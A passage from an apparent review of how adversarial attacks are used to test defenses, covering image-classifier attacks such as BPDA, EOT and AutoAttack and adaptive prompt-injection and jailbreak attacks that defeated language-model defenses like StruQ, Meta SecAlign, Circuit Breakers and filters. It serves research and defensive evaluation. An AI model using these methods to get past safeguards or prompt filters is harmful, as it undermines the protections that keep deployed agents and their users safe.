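Cinà and colleagues traced the first gap to a default setting: ART's version starts the search five times, while the original starts once. Extra starts normally make an attack more thorough, but here they used up the 2,000 passes before the program could look for smaller changes. A tester with more computing time might see a smaller gap. On ImageNet, the original code used a different loss function from AdvLib's, so the original isn't always the best version either.

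ART is by far the most actively developed library in the survey, yet its version of APGD did much worse on CIFAR-10 than the original implementation. Regular maintenance keeps code running, but someone still has to test how well the attacks work.

Another test checked whether attacks succeed when they may change a picture without limit. A correct attack always should, because it could replace the picture entirely. Foolbox's version of an attack called BB succeeded on only about 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 pictures, even though Foolbox's developers had helped invent BB. The original BB code crashed if any picture in a group was still correctly labeled after the first step, and Foolbox's version of another attack, FMN, crashed when it tried to read data outside the allowed range.

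AttackBench probably understates some problems because it always keeps the best image an attack finds, which corrects the fault Pintor and colleagues described. Its rankings also call for some caution because its developers helped create several of the top-scoring attacks, and two of them wrote AdvLib. They have published their code, so others can check the scores.

In their follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise users to inspect an attack's code before relying on it, especially where safety or regulation is at stake. They point out that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. A company could test its model in good faith with a weak version of an attack, pass, and still deploy a model that is easy to fool.

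### Errors that make attacks look too strong

Mistakes can also make an attack look stronger than it is. In November 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that they had reduced a new defense's robust accuracy to nearly zero. Their program altered each picture in up to 20 rounds and was supposed to keep every pixel value within 8 brightness levels of the original. It measured that limit from the previous round's output instead, so the changes could add up to 160 levels.

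Fort (2025), who had helped devise the defense, describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* being unable to reproduce the attack and then finding the mistake by reading its code. Zhang's team acknowledged the error in December, within weeks of publishing. Their corrected attack still reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, so the defense was weak, though less so than they had first reported.

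This is an argument for sharing attack code, since a written description would probably not have revealed the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered pictures and checking them with a separate program to catch changes that are too large.

Similar problems affect attacks on language models. Fang and colleagues re-examined six rebuilt jailbreaks whose success rates were, on average, 16.2 percentage points below the published ones. Rebuilding the details more carefully cut the average shortfall to 7.6 points, which shows that much of the apparent weakness had come from the earlier rebuilding.

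Faulty scoring can make an attack look more successful than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines automated judges that label harmless answers as harmful. If a judge gives an attack an 80% success rate but only half of the answers it flags are harmful, the corrected rate is 40%. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack called BoN from first place to last.

### What stars and forks can show

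Stars and forks are poor indicators of whether a tool is in good condition. Owotogbe and colleagues found that active tools had significantly more commits and contributors than inactive ones, but not significantly more forks. The study had only five active tools, so it could easily have missed a real difference in forks.

A repository's stars don't show whether its code is correct. In 2019, Carlini advised researchers not to use DEEPSEC to evaluate defenses until someone had confirmed that its remaining attacks and defenses were correct. Its developers last changed the code that year, but the repository has gained 145 stars since the end of 2019.

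Stars can also badly understate a tool's influence on defense research. AutoAttack has 733, which puts it twelfth among the 28 tools, although it is the standard test for new image defenses. Downloads and lists of dependent projects measure use better, but they include students and automated systems, and they don't show whether anyone improved a defense as a result. To find that out, researchers would have to read the defense papers to see which attacks the authors ran and whether the results led them to change or abandon a design.

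## Using released attacks to test defenses

Published attack code can speed up defense research by quickly showing that a defense doesn't work. In 2018, researchers had to do a good deal of custom work on each defense to show this. By the end of 2020, they had a ready-made test that could do much of that work in hours, and a public leaderboard that used it.

### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined defenses from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It covered defenses claimed to be robust against a white-box attacker, who has full access to the model and the defense. It left out two defenses that came with mathematical proofs and one claimed only to stop black-box attackers, who can't look inside the model. Nine papers remained, including one on a method for detecting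 adversarial examples that was not intended as a defense but was said to be hard to evade. Because the study included every paper that met its conditions, whether or not it looked weak, its results are some guide to how common the problem was.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the model's gradient useless to an attacker. Projected gradient descent (PGD) and similar attacks use the gradient to search for small changes to an input that make the model misclassify it. When the gradient is useless, these attacks fail even though many such changes still exist within the allowed range. The model then looks robust until someone finds another way to search for them.

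Some defenses "shatter" the gradient, which means that it is missing or wrong. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues developed a technique for such cases called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the whole defense as normal but, when computing the gradient, replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation. If the step g changes the picture only a little, the attacker can treat it as doing nothing:

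∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z) at z = g(x)

Here f is the classifier. The result is slightly wrong at each step but good enough to guide the attack over many steps.

Other defenses alter the picture or the network at random each time the model runs, so a gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over several runs, a technique known as Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Averaging over ten runs per step was enough to defeat one of these defenses. When a defense processes a picture repeatedly before classifying it, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously on its way back through those stages. An attacker can get around this with BPDA, or by searching only among pictures that the processing leaves unchanged.

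The table compares accuracy under the original authors' attacks with accuracy under the new ones.

| Defense | What it does | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Removes and restores pixels, or rebuilds the picture from patches | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
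| PixelDefend | Moves the picture toward a more typical one | 46% | 9% |

The designers of random resizing had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues' version succeeded on every picture, even though they aimed for a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. They also reduced accuracy to 0% for a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network and to 5% for the detection method. They only partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits.

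The two papers without the flaw both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their claims. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy under attack, and a related method kept 15% under a tighter limit on changes to the input. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made it less effective. The encoding's designers had reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced it to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to training against a comparatively weak attack.

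"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists signs of obfuscated gradients that a tester can check for. A defense may have them if a single-step attack beats one with many steps, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed, or an attack with no limit on changes still sometimes fails. The thermometer encoding paper had reported one of these signs. Adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

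Only four of the nine defenses had complete public code at the time. Athalye and colleagues released their own versions of all nine, along with the attacks, so later researchers could start from working examples. Researchers still had to understand each defense to adapt the attack techniques to it.

### How AutoAttack works

The 2019 testing guidelines by Carlini and colleagues didn't solve the problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even authors who tried to follow them could test their defenses badly. Croce and Hein blamed the lack of a procedure that worked without adjustment for each new defense. Their answer, AutoAttack, runs four attacks:

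- APGD, the form of PGD that sets its own step size, with the usual loss function (cross-entropy).
- APGD with a new loss function, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again trying nine labels. It counts as a success only if the change is within the limit.
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 random attempts per picture and uses the model's output scores but no gradients.

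With ordinary PGD, the tester has to choose a step size, and a poor choice can make a weak model look robust. APGD starts with large steps, twice the size of the limit ε, to explore the whole allowed range. It then checks its progress at set points, the first of which is step 22 in a run of 100. If fewer than 17 of those 22 steps raised the loss, the program halves the step size and returns to the best picture so far. It also halves the step size if there is no improvement at the current size for a whole period between checks. The user chooses only the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

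The new loss function deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A developer can cause this, even by accident, simply by multiplying all the model's output scores by a large number, which makes the model more confident without changing any label. Croce and Hein's loss is a ratio, so the multiplication cancels out:

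loss = −(z_correct − z_wrong) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_correct is the score for the correct label, z_wrong is the highest score for any other label, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If a model gives the correct label 10 and the next two labels 7 and 4, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the loss. One published model labeled 81.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. APGD reduced its accuracy to 79.7% with cross-entropy and to 41.2% with the new loss. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that aims at one chosen label.

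FAB and Square Attack have few settings. Croce and Hein gave them values that work well across many models and kept those values throughout.

Consider how the four attacks combine on ten pictures. Suppose a model labels pictures 1 to 9 correctly and gets picture 10 wrong without any attack. Tested separately, the attacks might give these results:

| Attack | Pictures on which it fools the model | Robust accuracy |
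|---|---|---|
| APGD, usual loss | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| APGD, new loss | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| FAB | 3, 5 | 70% |
| Square Attack | 6 | 80% |
| All four together | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 30% |

Only pictures 7, 8 and 9 survive every attack, so AutoAttack reports 30%. Averaging the four separate results would give 65%, which would badly overstate the model's robustness, because an attacker can try all four attacks and needs only one to work. To save time, the program runs the attacks in order and drops each picture as soon as an attack succeeds on it. In this example, FAB would only have to attack pictures 6 to 9.

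### Re-testing published defenses

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, excluding randomized defenses. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for 48 of them. It fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. Most of the others lost between one and seven points. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original paper's figure, which came from an attack that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomized defenses, using EOT to average out the randomness. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven.

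No single attack would have been enough to test the defenses in the next table, which gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and three other defenses.

| Defense | Reported | APGD, usual loss | APGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
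| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Jacobian regularization | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

FAB did not fool k-Winners-Take-All on any image, while Square Attack was the strongest attack against it but the weakest against the other three defenses. A tester who attacked bilateral adversarial training using only the usual loss would have gotten almost exactly the reported figure.

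The results also changed the ranking of defenses. Bilateral adversarial training had appeared well ahead of Mądry and colleagues' older method but turned out to be well behind it. Researchers who had trusted the published numbers might have spent months building on the weaker method. The 49 models are not a random sample, however, because some authors didn't reply to requests or couldn't supply a model or code.

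### RobustBench

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes public leaderboards with more than 120 results and a collection of more than 80 trained models, called the Model Zoo. The leaderboards use AutoAttack as the initial test for every entry. An earlier site, RobustML, relied on volunteers to attack the listed defenses, but they did so too rarely to keep it current.

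It accepts a defense only if the model

- generally has gradients that aren't zero,
- gives the same output every time for the same picture, and
- doesn't run an optimization procedure while classifying.

These conditions closely match the three forms of obfuscated gradients, and they keep out designs that often defeat standard attacks without making a model more robust. Entrants must also have a public paper and share the trained model with the maintainers, but they don't have to make the model public. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. For one typical CIFAR-10 model, this took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor, and repeated runs gave almost identical results. The maintainers may list a model they haven't received, but they label its result as unverified and may later remove it.

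Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions could discourage research on the excluded designs. They consider the conditions unavoidable for now because no standard test works reliably on such defenses, and they promise to relax them if one appears. This is a reasonable compromise, given how many of the excluded kinds of defense had failed in 2018, but a design's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence that it doesn't work.

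### Can a defense be fitted to the test?

Defense developers know which four attacks AutoAttack will run, so they could produce a model that resists those attacks and little else, either deliberately or by keeping whichever design scores best. Croce and colleagues anticipated this and invite outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, which they describe in their software's instructions as complementary to the standard test. Anyone who finds a lower robust accuracy can report it through a form, and the leaderboard lists the "best known" figure beside AutoAttack's.

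AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks finish, because that suggests the gradients are misleading. The maintainers added the warning after studying k-Winners-Take-All. When they restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, the model's robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

The main CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench had 98 defenses in April 2026. For 82 of them, the best known estimate of robust accuracy was the same as AutoAttack's. For another 12, it was lower by less than half a point. The other four had larger gaps: k-Winners-Take-All, two models that use MeanSparse, and one that uses a neural ODE block. A separate RobustBench leaderboard lists another MeanSparse model with a gap of 2.5 points.

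MeanSparse and the neural ODE entry both modify a network that someone else had already made robust, so readers can compare their results with the original network's.

| Modification | Original network | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, separate leaderboard | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
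| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the modified network appeared more robust when tested with AutoAttack alone, but better-suited attacks removed the entire gain. Against MeanSparse, testers combined APGD with BPDA, the technique from 2018. Against the neural ODE model, they also used adversarial examples made on the original network. That model would have ranked fifth based on AutoAttack alone, but it ranked sixteenth. The leaderboard did not flag the MeanSparse results as potentially unreliable, so its automatic warning misses some such cases.

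These results show that a small lead under AutoAttack can be misleading when a defense adds something new to a network, but not that anyone fitted a defense to the test on purpose. The 82 unchanged figures offer little reassurance, because some may belong to models that nobody has seriously attacked since. Studies in 2020 and 2025 found that adaptive attacks defeat many defenses that had passed weaker tests.

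### Is the default setting realistic?

The main leaderboard allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 levels out of 255. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) that this makes AutoAttack unrealistically strong, since a simple detector can spot the altered pictures. Their detector looks for unusual frequency patterns in either the picture or the network's internal signals. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled an unprotected network on every picture, but only 0.33% of the pictures also got past a version of the detector that uses internal signals. The figures were 47% for DeepFool and 41% for Carlini-Wagner, two older attacks that look for small changes.

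The detector also worked better on larger images. In one comparison on ImageNet, it missed 11% of the images altered by AutoAttack at 32 by 32 pixels and 4.3% at 64 by 64. Lorenz and colleagues worry that such a severe benchmark could hold back methods that would be useful in practice.

Lorenz and colleagues' experiment shows that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect, but AutoAttack isn't designed to hide them. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for changes that fool both it and the classifier. The network in the experiment also hadn't been trained to resist attacks, so much smaller changes would have fooled it. Lorenz and colleagues tried lower limits on the size of the changes and still found AutoAttack easier to detect than the older attacks. That supports their narrower point that a leaderboard score is weak evidence about a system with a detector in front of it.

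Croce and colleagues had already conceded that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. They regard resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient, and note that attacks in the physical world usually look different. They consider small changes a realistic threat when an attacker can submit an image file directly. They also defend research on small changes for its other benefits, such as models that adapt better to new tasks. They planned to add leaderboards for other kinds of change.

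### What a common test changed

Released attacks have most clearly affected how some authors test their own defenses. Eleven entries on the April 2026 leaderboard, from three papers published in 2020 and 2021, list results that the authors obtained themselves with AutoAttack and another attack. When the maintainers ran AutoAttack, their figures were within 0.13 points of those results. Lorenz and colleagues, who criticize the benchmark, wrote in 2022 that AutoAttack dominated most recent evaluations, but they gave no count.

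The model collection has also made attacks easier to develop. Researchers had often tried new attacks on the same two well-known defenses, including the one by Mądry and colleagues. By 2021 the best attacks on that model differed by only a few hundredths of a point, so researchers could hardly tell from it which attack was stronger. Croce and colleagues cite four papers that had already used their collection to test new attacks.

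*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) evaluates AutoAE, a program that assembles its own combination of attacks from a pool that includes AutoAttack's components. AutoAE repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that fool the model on the most additional pictures per step. Liu, Peng and Tang built one combination for each of two ways of measuring changes to a picture, then ran them unaltered on 45 RobustBench defenses. For 29 of these, they found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had before. Shared attacks and models clearly sped up testing here. But none of the figures on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard are credited to AutoAE, so its "best known" column may be missing some results.

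There is less evidence about reviewers. Two of the three published NeurIPS reviews of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) mentioned AutoAttack, which came out the same year. One reviewer asked whether automated attacks could replace the paper's custom ones, and another asked how many of its 13 defenses needed a custom attack. After reading the reply, the first reviewer accepted that adaptive attacks can often do better. Because the paper is about attacks, these reviews don't show how often reviewers of defense papers ask for AutoAttack results.

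A shared test that is easy to run probably also leads some researchers to drop weak defenses before publishing them. That would speed up research, but abandoned projects leave no public record, and nobody has counted them. The benchmark may also have steered researchers toward adversarial training, which its rules accept and its top entries use. It can't be the only reason they favor adversarial training, though, because Croce and Hein had already found variants of it to be the most robust defenses before the leaderboard existed.

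## Training and testing against a fixed set of attacks

Researchers publish and reuse both attack programs and stored attacks, such as altered pictures or jailbreak prompts. They can rerun a program on a new model to look for that model's own weaknesses, but a stored attack only shows where an earlier model failed. They therefore learn much less from training or testing a defense on stored attacks. Many defenses that looked strong in the papers introducing them failed soon afterwards because they had been trained or tested on stored attacks.

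### Adversarial training

The clearest benefit defenders have gained from published attacks is adversarial training, in which an attack runs throughout a model's training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one optimization problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner part is the attacker's familiar problem of finding the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. E stands for the average over all pictures. The outer part is the developer's problem, which is to choose parameters θ that keep this worst-case average low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues used PGD to approximate it. Training then repeats these steps:

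1. Take a small batch of training pictures and their correct labels.
2. Run PGD on each picture against the model in its current state, starting from a random point inside the limit.
3. Compute the model's loss on the altered pictures, still using the correct labels.
4. Adjust θ slightly to lower that loss.
5. Take the next batch and run PGD afresh, because the model has changed.

Changing θ in step 4 also changes which δ is worst, but Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the current worst δ still gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but in the experiments the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

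On MNIST, FGSM cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network labeled 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the paper. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.8% under the strongest attack, and AutoAttack later lowered the 45.8% only to 44.0%. The CIFAR-10 network had trained only on PGD, but it was still 46.8% accurate against an attack with a different loss function. On MNIST, however, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell sharply once changes were slightly larger than those used in training.

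The CIFAR-10 training that produced this robustness ran seven PGD steps for each batch, so every update took about eight gradient computations instead of one. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was about eight percentage points lower than with ordinary training. The network also had to be large, because small networks trained against PGD gave every picture the same label.

### Training on weak or stored attacks

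Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on FGSM, which needs much less computation than PGD because it takes a single step. When the attack was allowed to make large changes, those networks learned to handle pictures altered by FGSM but had no resistance to PGD, and they also did poorly on unaltered pictures. FGSM produces such a narrow range of changes that a network can learn to recognize them. When only smaller changes are allowed, FGSM finds changes close to PGD's and is a reasonable attack to train on.

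Stored attacks also become outdated as the model trains. Suppose a developer runs PGD once on every training picture, saves the results and trains on them. The model soon classifies the saved pictures correctly, but training also alters its gradients, so running PGD again would find changes that the model wasn't trained on.

Several well-known defenses for language models nevertheless relied on attacks that their designers prepared in advance. StruQ and Meta SecAlign both train a model to treat a marked part of its input as data and to ignore any instructions there. Meta SecAlign builds its training examples from ordinary requests with accompanying text, using a fixed template to insert a second, unrelated request into the text. It then trains the model to prefer an answer to the first request over an answer to the second. Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks by changing its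 internal activations.

Meta SecAlign, StruQ and Circuit Breakers all did well against the attacks in their own papers, but Nasr and colleagues broke them with attacks optimized against each defense. Meta SecAlign's designers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, and an automated search raised it to 96%. Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for attacks that work, succeeded in every case tried against StruQ and on 100% of harmful requests against Circuit Breakers.

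An old attack sometimes needs only small changes to break a defense. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an earlier test in which Schwinn and Geisler modified an attack that Circuit Breakers' designers had used in their own evaluation. With three changes, the attack succeeded every time on both released Circuit Breakers models.

Generating new attacks doesn't solve the problem if they all resemble one another. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to generate attacks on a small Qwen model, then trained the model on them. The attacker found a few phrasings that worked and kept varying them, so most of its attacks followed two templates. One family of attacks that was not in the training data succeeded 25.7% of the time before training and 30.7% after.

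He and colleagues present this as a failure to generalize, but their fuller results show that narrow training helped, though it left the model easy to attack. Averaged over all the unseen fixed attacks, the success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. A fresh search against the trained model succeeded 40.0% of the time, down from 57.5% before training.

The researchers also rewarded the attacker for strategies it hadn't used before. Over five rounds, the success rate of an unseen attack fell from 50% to 20% with this reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. The two runs started from very different levels and finished only five points apart, so this is weak evidence that variety helped.

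### Reusing an adaptive attack

The same problem arises in testing. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to testing a model on held-out data. If the designers change the defense afterwards, they need a new attack. An attack adapted to one defense becomes static when researchers run it unchanged on the next.

This happened often in the defenses that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They report that almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose 13 recent defenses for image and audio classifiers from three leading conferences. Almost all of these defenses had already undergone some adaptive testing, but the team defeated every one at least partly, reducing its accuracy substantially below what had been claimed.

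Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defenses to illustrate different ideas, not at random, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported on every defense they initially selected, so they didn't drop any that proved hard to break. The designers of all but one defense acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the designers of the remaining one didn't reply.

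The attacks needed no new techniques. In 2018, researchers had to invent methods such as BPDA to break defenses, but by 2020 the existing tools were enough and people were applying them badly. Many researchers tested a new defense by running an attack that had defeated an earlier one, without considering how the two defenses differed. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that attack papers contributed to this problem, because they usually present only the successful attack and not the steps that led to it. In their own paper, Tramèr and colleagues therefore describe the whole process for each defense, including their first guesses. They also released their code.

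k-Winners-Take-All, one of the 13 defenses, shows why a tester may need to change the attack. In each layer of the network, the defense keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. If a layer produces 5, 3.0, 2.9 and 1 and keeps the top two, it passes on 5, 3.0, 0 and 0. A tiny change to the picture might raise 2.9 to 3.1, and the layer would then pass on 5, 0, 3.1 and 0. Jumps like this make the gradient useless. Ordinary PGD will therefore fail, and the tester will conclude that the model is robust unless they understand the defense and try a search that doesn't depend on the exact gradient.

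Another common mistake was to optimize a loss function that didn't match the attack's goal. Suppose a defense combines a classifier with a detector, and an attack maximizes the sum of its scores for fooling each. One altered picture scores 10 against the classifier and 0 against the detector, which catches it. Another scores 3 against each and gets past both. The attack selects the first picture because its total is 10 rather than 6, so it can fail even if its search is perfect. Tramèr and colleagues advise choosing a loss function for which a higher value always means a stronger attack.

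Many papers claimed that combining a new defense with adversarial training was more robust than using either method alone. Many of these combinations were actually less robust than adversarial training by itself, because the attack used in training couldn't reliably find adversarial examples against the new defense.

Tramèr and colleagues overstated their case when they concluded that people can't automate adaptive attacks and must tailor them to each defense. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) reported that a partly automated method beat AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defenses. But their point about tailoring still applies to anyone who runs an existing attack with its default settings.

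### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot these lessons when they turned to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025, they say that testing of language model defenses had become worse than testing of image defenses was a decade earlier. Most papers used stored prompts or ran a general attack such as GCG without adapting it. To show the effect, they attacked 12 defenses of four types:

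- Prompting defenses add instructions. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt optimized to prevent harmful answers.
- Training defenses change the model itself. These were Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign.
- Filters are separate models that look for attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
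- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading suspicious text. MELON runs an agent a second time with a different request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again.

For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The automated attacks generated a text, tried it on the defended system, and used the response to improve the next attempt. The table gives results for the seven defenses they tested on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The adaptive attack was an automated search with up to 800 tries for each of 80 cases.

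| Defense | Type | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

Against RPO, a defense against jailbreaks, a reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and a gradient-based attack 96%. Against Data Sentinel, the attackers made the model switch to a task they chose, which it did with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

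The adaptive attack had up to 800 tries, many more than the static attacks, so the table's two columns don't isolate the effect of adaptation. But it rarely needed all 800. Half of its successes in these tests came within 13 to 46 tries, depending on the defense.

PIGuard did best in the table, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

The results for a different model, GPT-5 Mini, show most clearly how a fixed test can mislead. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, even with no defense, so adding a defense that did nothing would still have produced a perfect score. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model, 47% with Spotlighting, and 49% with PIGuard, so some of the defenses may have helped. Nasr and colleagues expect an attacker with a larger budget would do much better.

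He and colleagues later found a smaller gap when they tested seven of the same defenses on two small open models. On a Qwen model, the most successful fixed attack on each defense worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they chose because the models were vulnerable on them. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases.

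Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition, with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to inject prompts into AI agents. Participants saw what the agent did after each attempt but didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario. The researchers could compare people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them. Of the three people who tried all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

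Several hundred people have an obvious advantage over a single run of a program. In the competition, a defense could also make attacks harder without stopping them. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. In other comparisons, attacks succeeded more often when the model was defended. Against a smaller Gemini model, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% with no defense. These percentages depend heavily on who took part and how often they tried, so they are a poor way to rank defenses.

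### Why researchers keep reusing old attacks

One reason is that text has no equivalent of PGD. GCG takes about 250,000 runs of the target model to build one short string, and researchers often have to adjust such attacks for each target before they work. Skilled human attackers are expensive and hard to recruit. He and colleagues limited their adaptive tests to 40 cases because running every attack on all 420 would have cost too much.

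*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues didn't release the code for their search. Chen, Peng and colleagues rebuilt it and published their version a year later. Using cheaper models for the attacking and judging has brought the cost of a full test on the 80 AgentDojo cases below $200. Another team, He and colleagues, had also rebuilt the search from the paper. Withholding the code therefore didn't keep the search from other researchers for long, but each team had to rebuild it before testing a defense this way.

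Released attack code doesn't always work on a new target. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defense against prompt injection, tried to test that defense with PISmith, a published program that trains an attacker by reinforcement learning. In most tests, none of the attacker's attempts earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. Instead of reporting a success rate near zero, the paper states that a failed search is no evidence of robustness, and it claims only that the defense resists fixed attacks.

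Fixed attacks also let readers compare results between papers that use the same stored prompts. An adaptive attack differs for each defense, and its success depends on the attacker's skill and budget. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures don't rank the 12 defenses. *RAISED* points out that its choice of fixed attacks matches the standard procedure of the three benchmarks it used.

Peer review may add to the problem. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues say in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that reviewers have seen so many defenses fail that they now expect near-perfection. Reviewers often suspect that a defense needs more testing even when they have no evidence against it, and authors rarely have time to run new tests during the review. If that's right, authors who report a serious weakness in their own defense make rejection more likely, while testing against familiar attacks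 is less risky. Eykholt and colleagues give no figures on rejections, so it's hard to know how much this matters.

### What a static test can show

A defense that fails against old attacks will fail against new ones too, so a static test can rule out bad ideas with little effort. It can also show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. Some real attackers copy prompts they find online, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against such unsophisticated attacks. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient."

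Nicholas Carlini, the guidelines' lead author, had seen readers mistake this minimum for a goal. In a 2017 paper, he and a colleague tested some defenses against an attacker who didn't know a defense was there, solely to show that the defenses failed even then. Others later cited the paper as a reason to study such attackers. The guidelines say that the two researchers regret not making their purpose clearer.

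Chen and colleagues give an example of what a static test can miss. They compared Meta SecAlign's training method with a new one called SecPO on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. SEP, one of the benchmarks in the table, tests whether a model follows instructions hidden in ordinary text.

| Test | No defense | Meta SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive search | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
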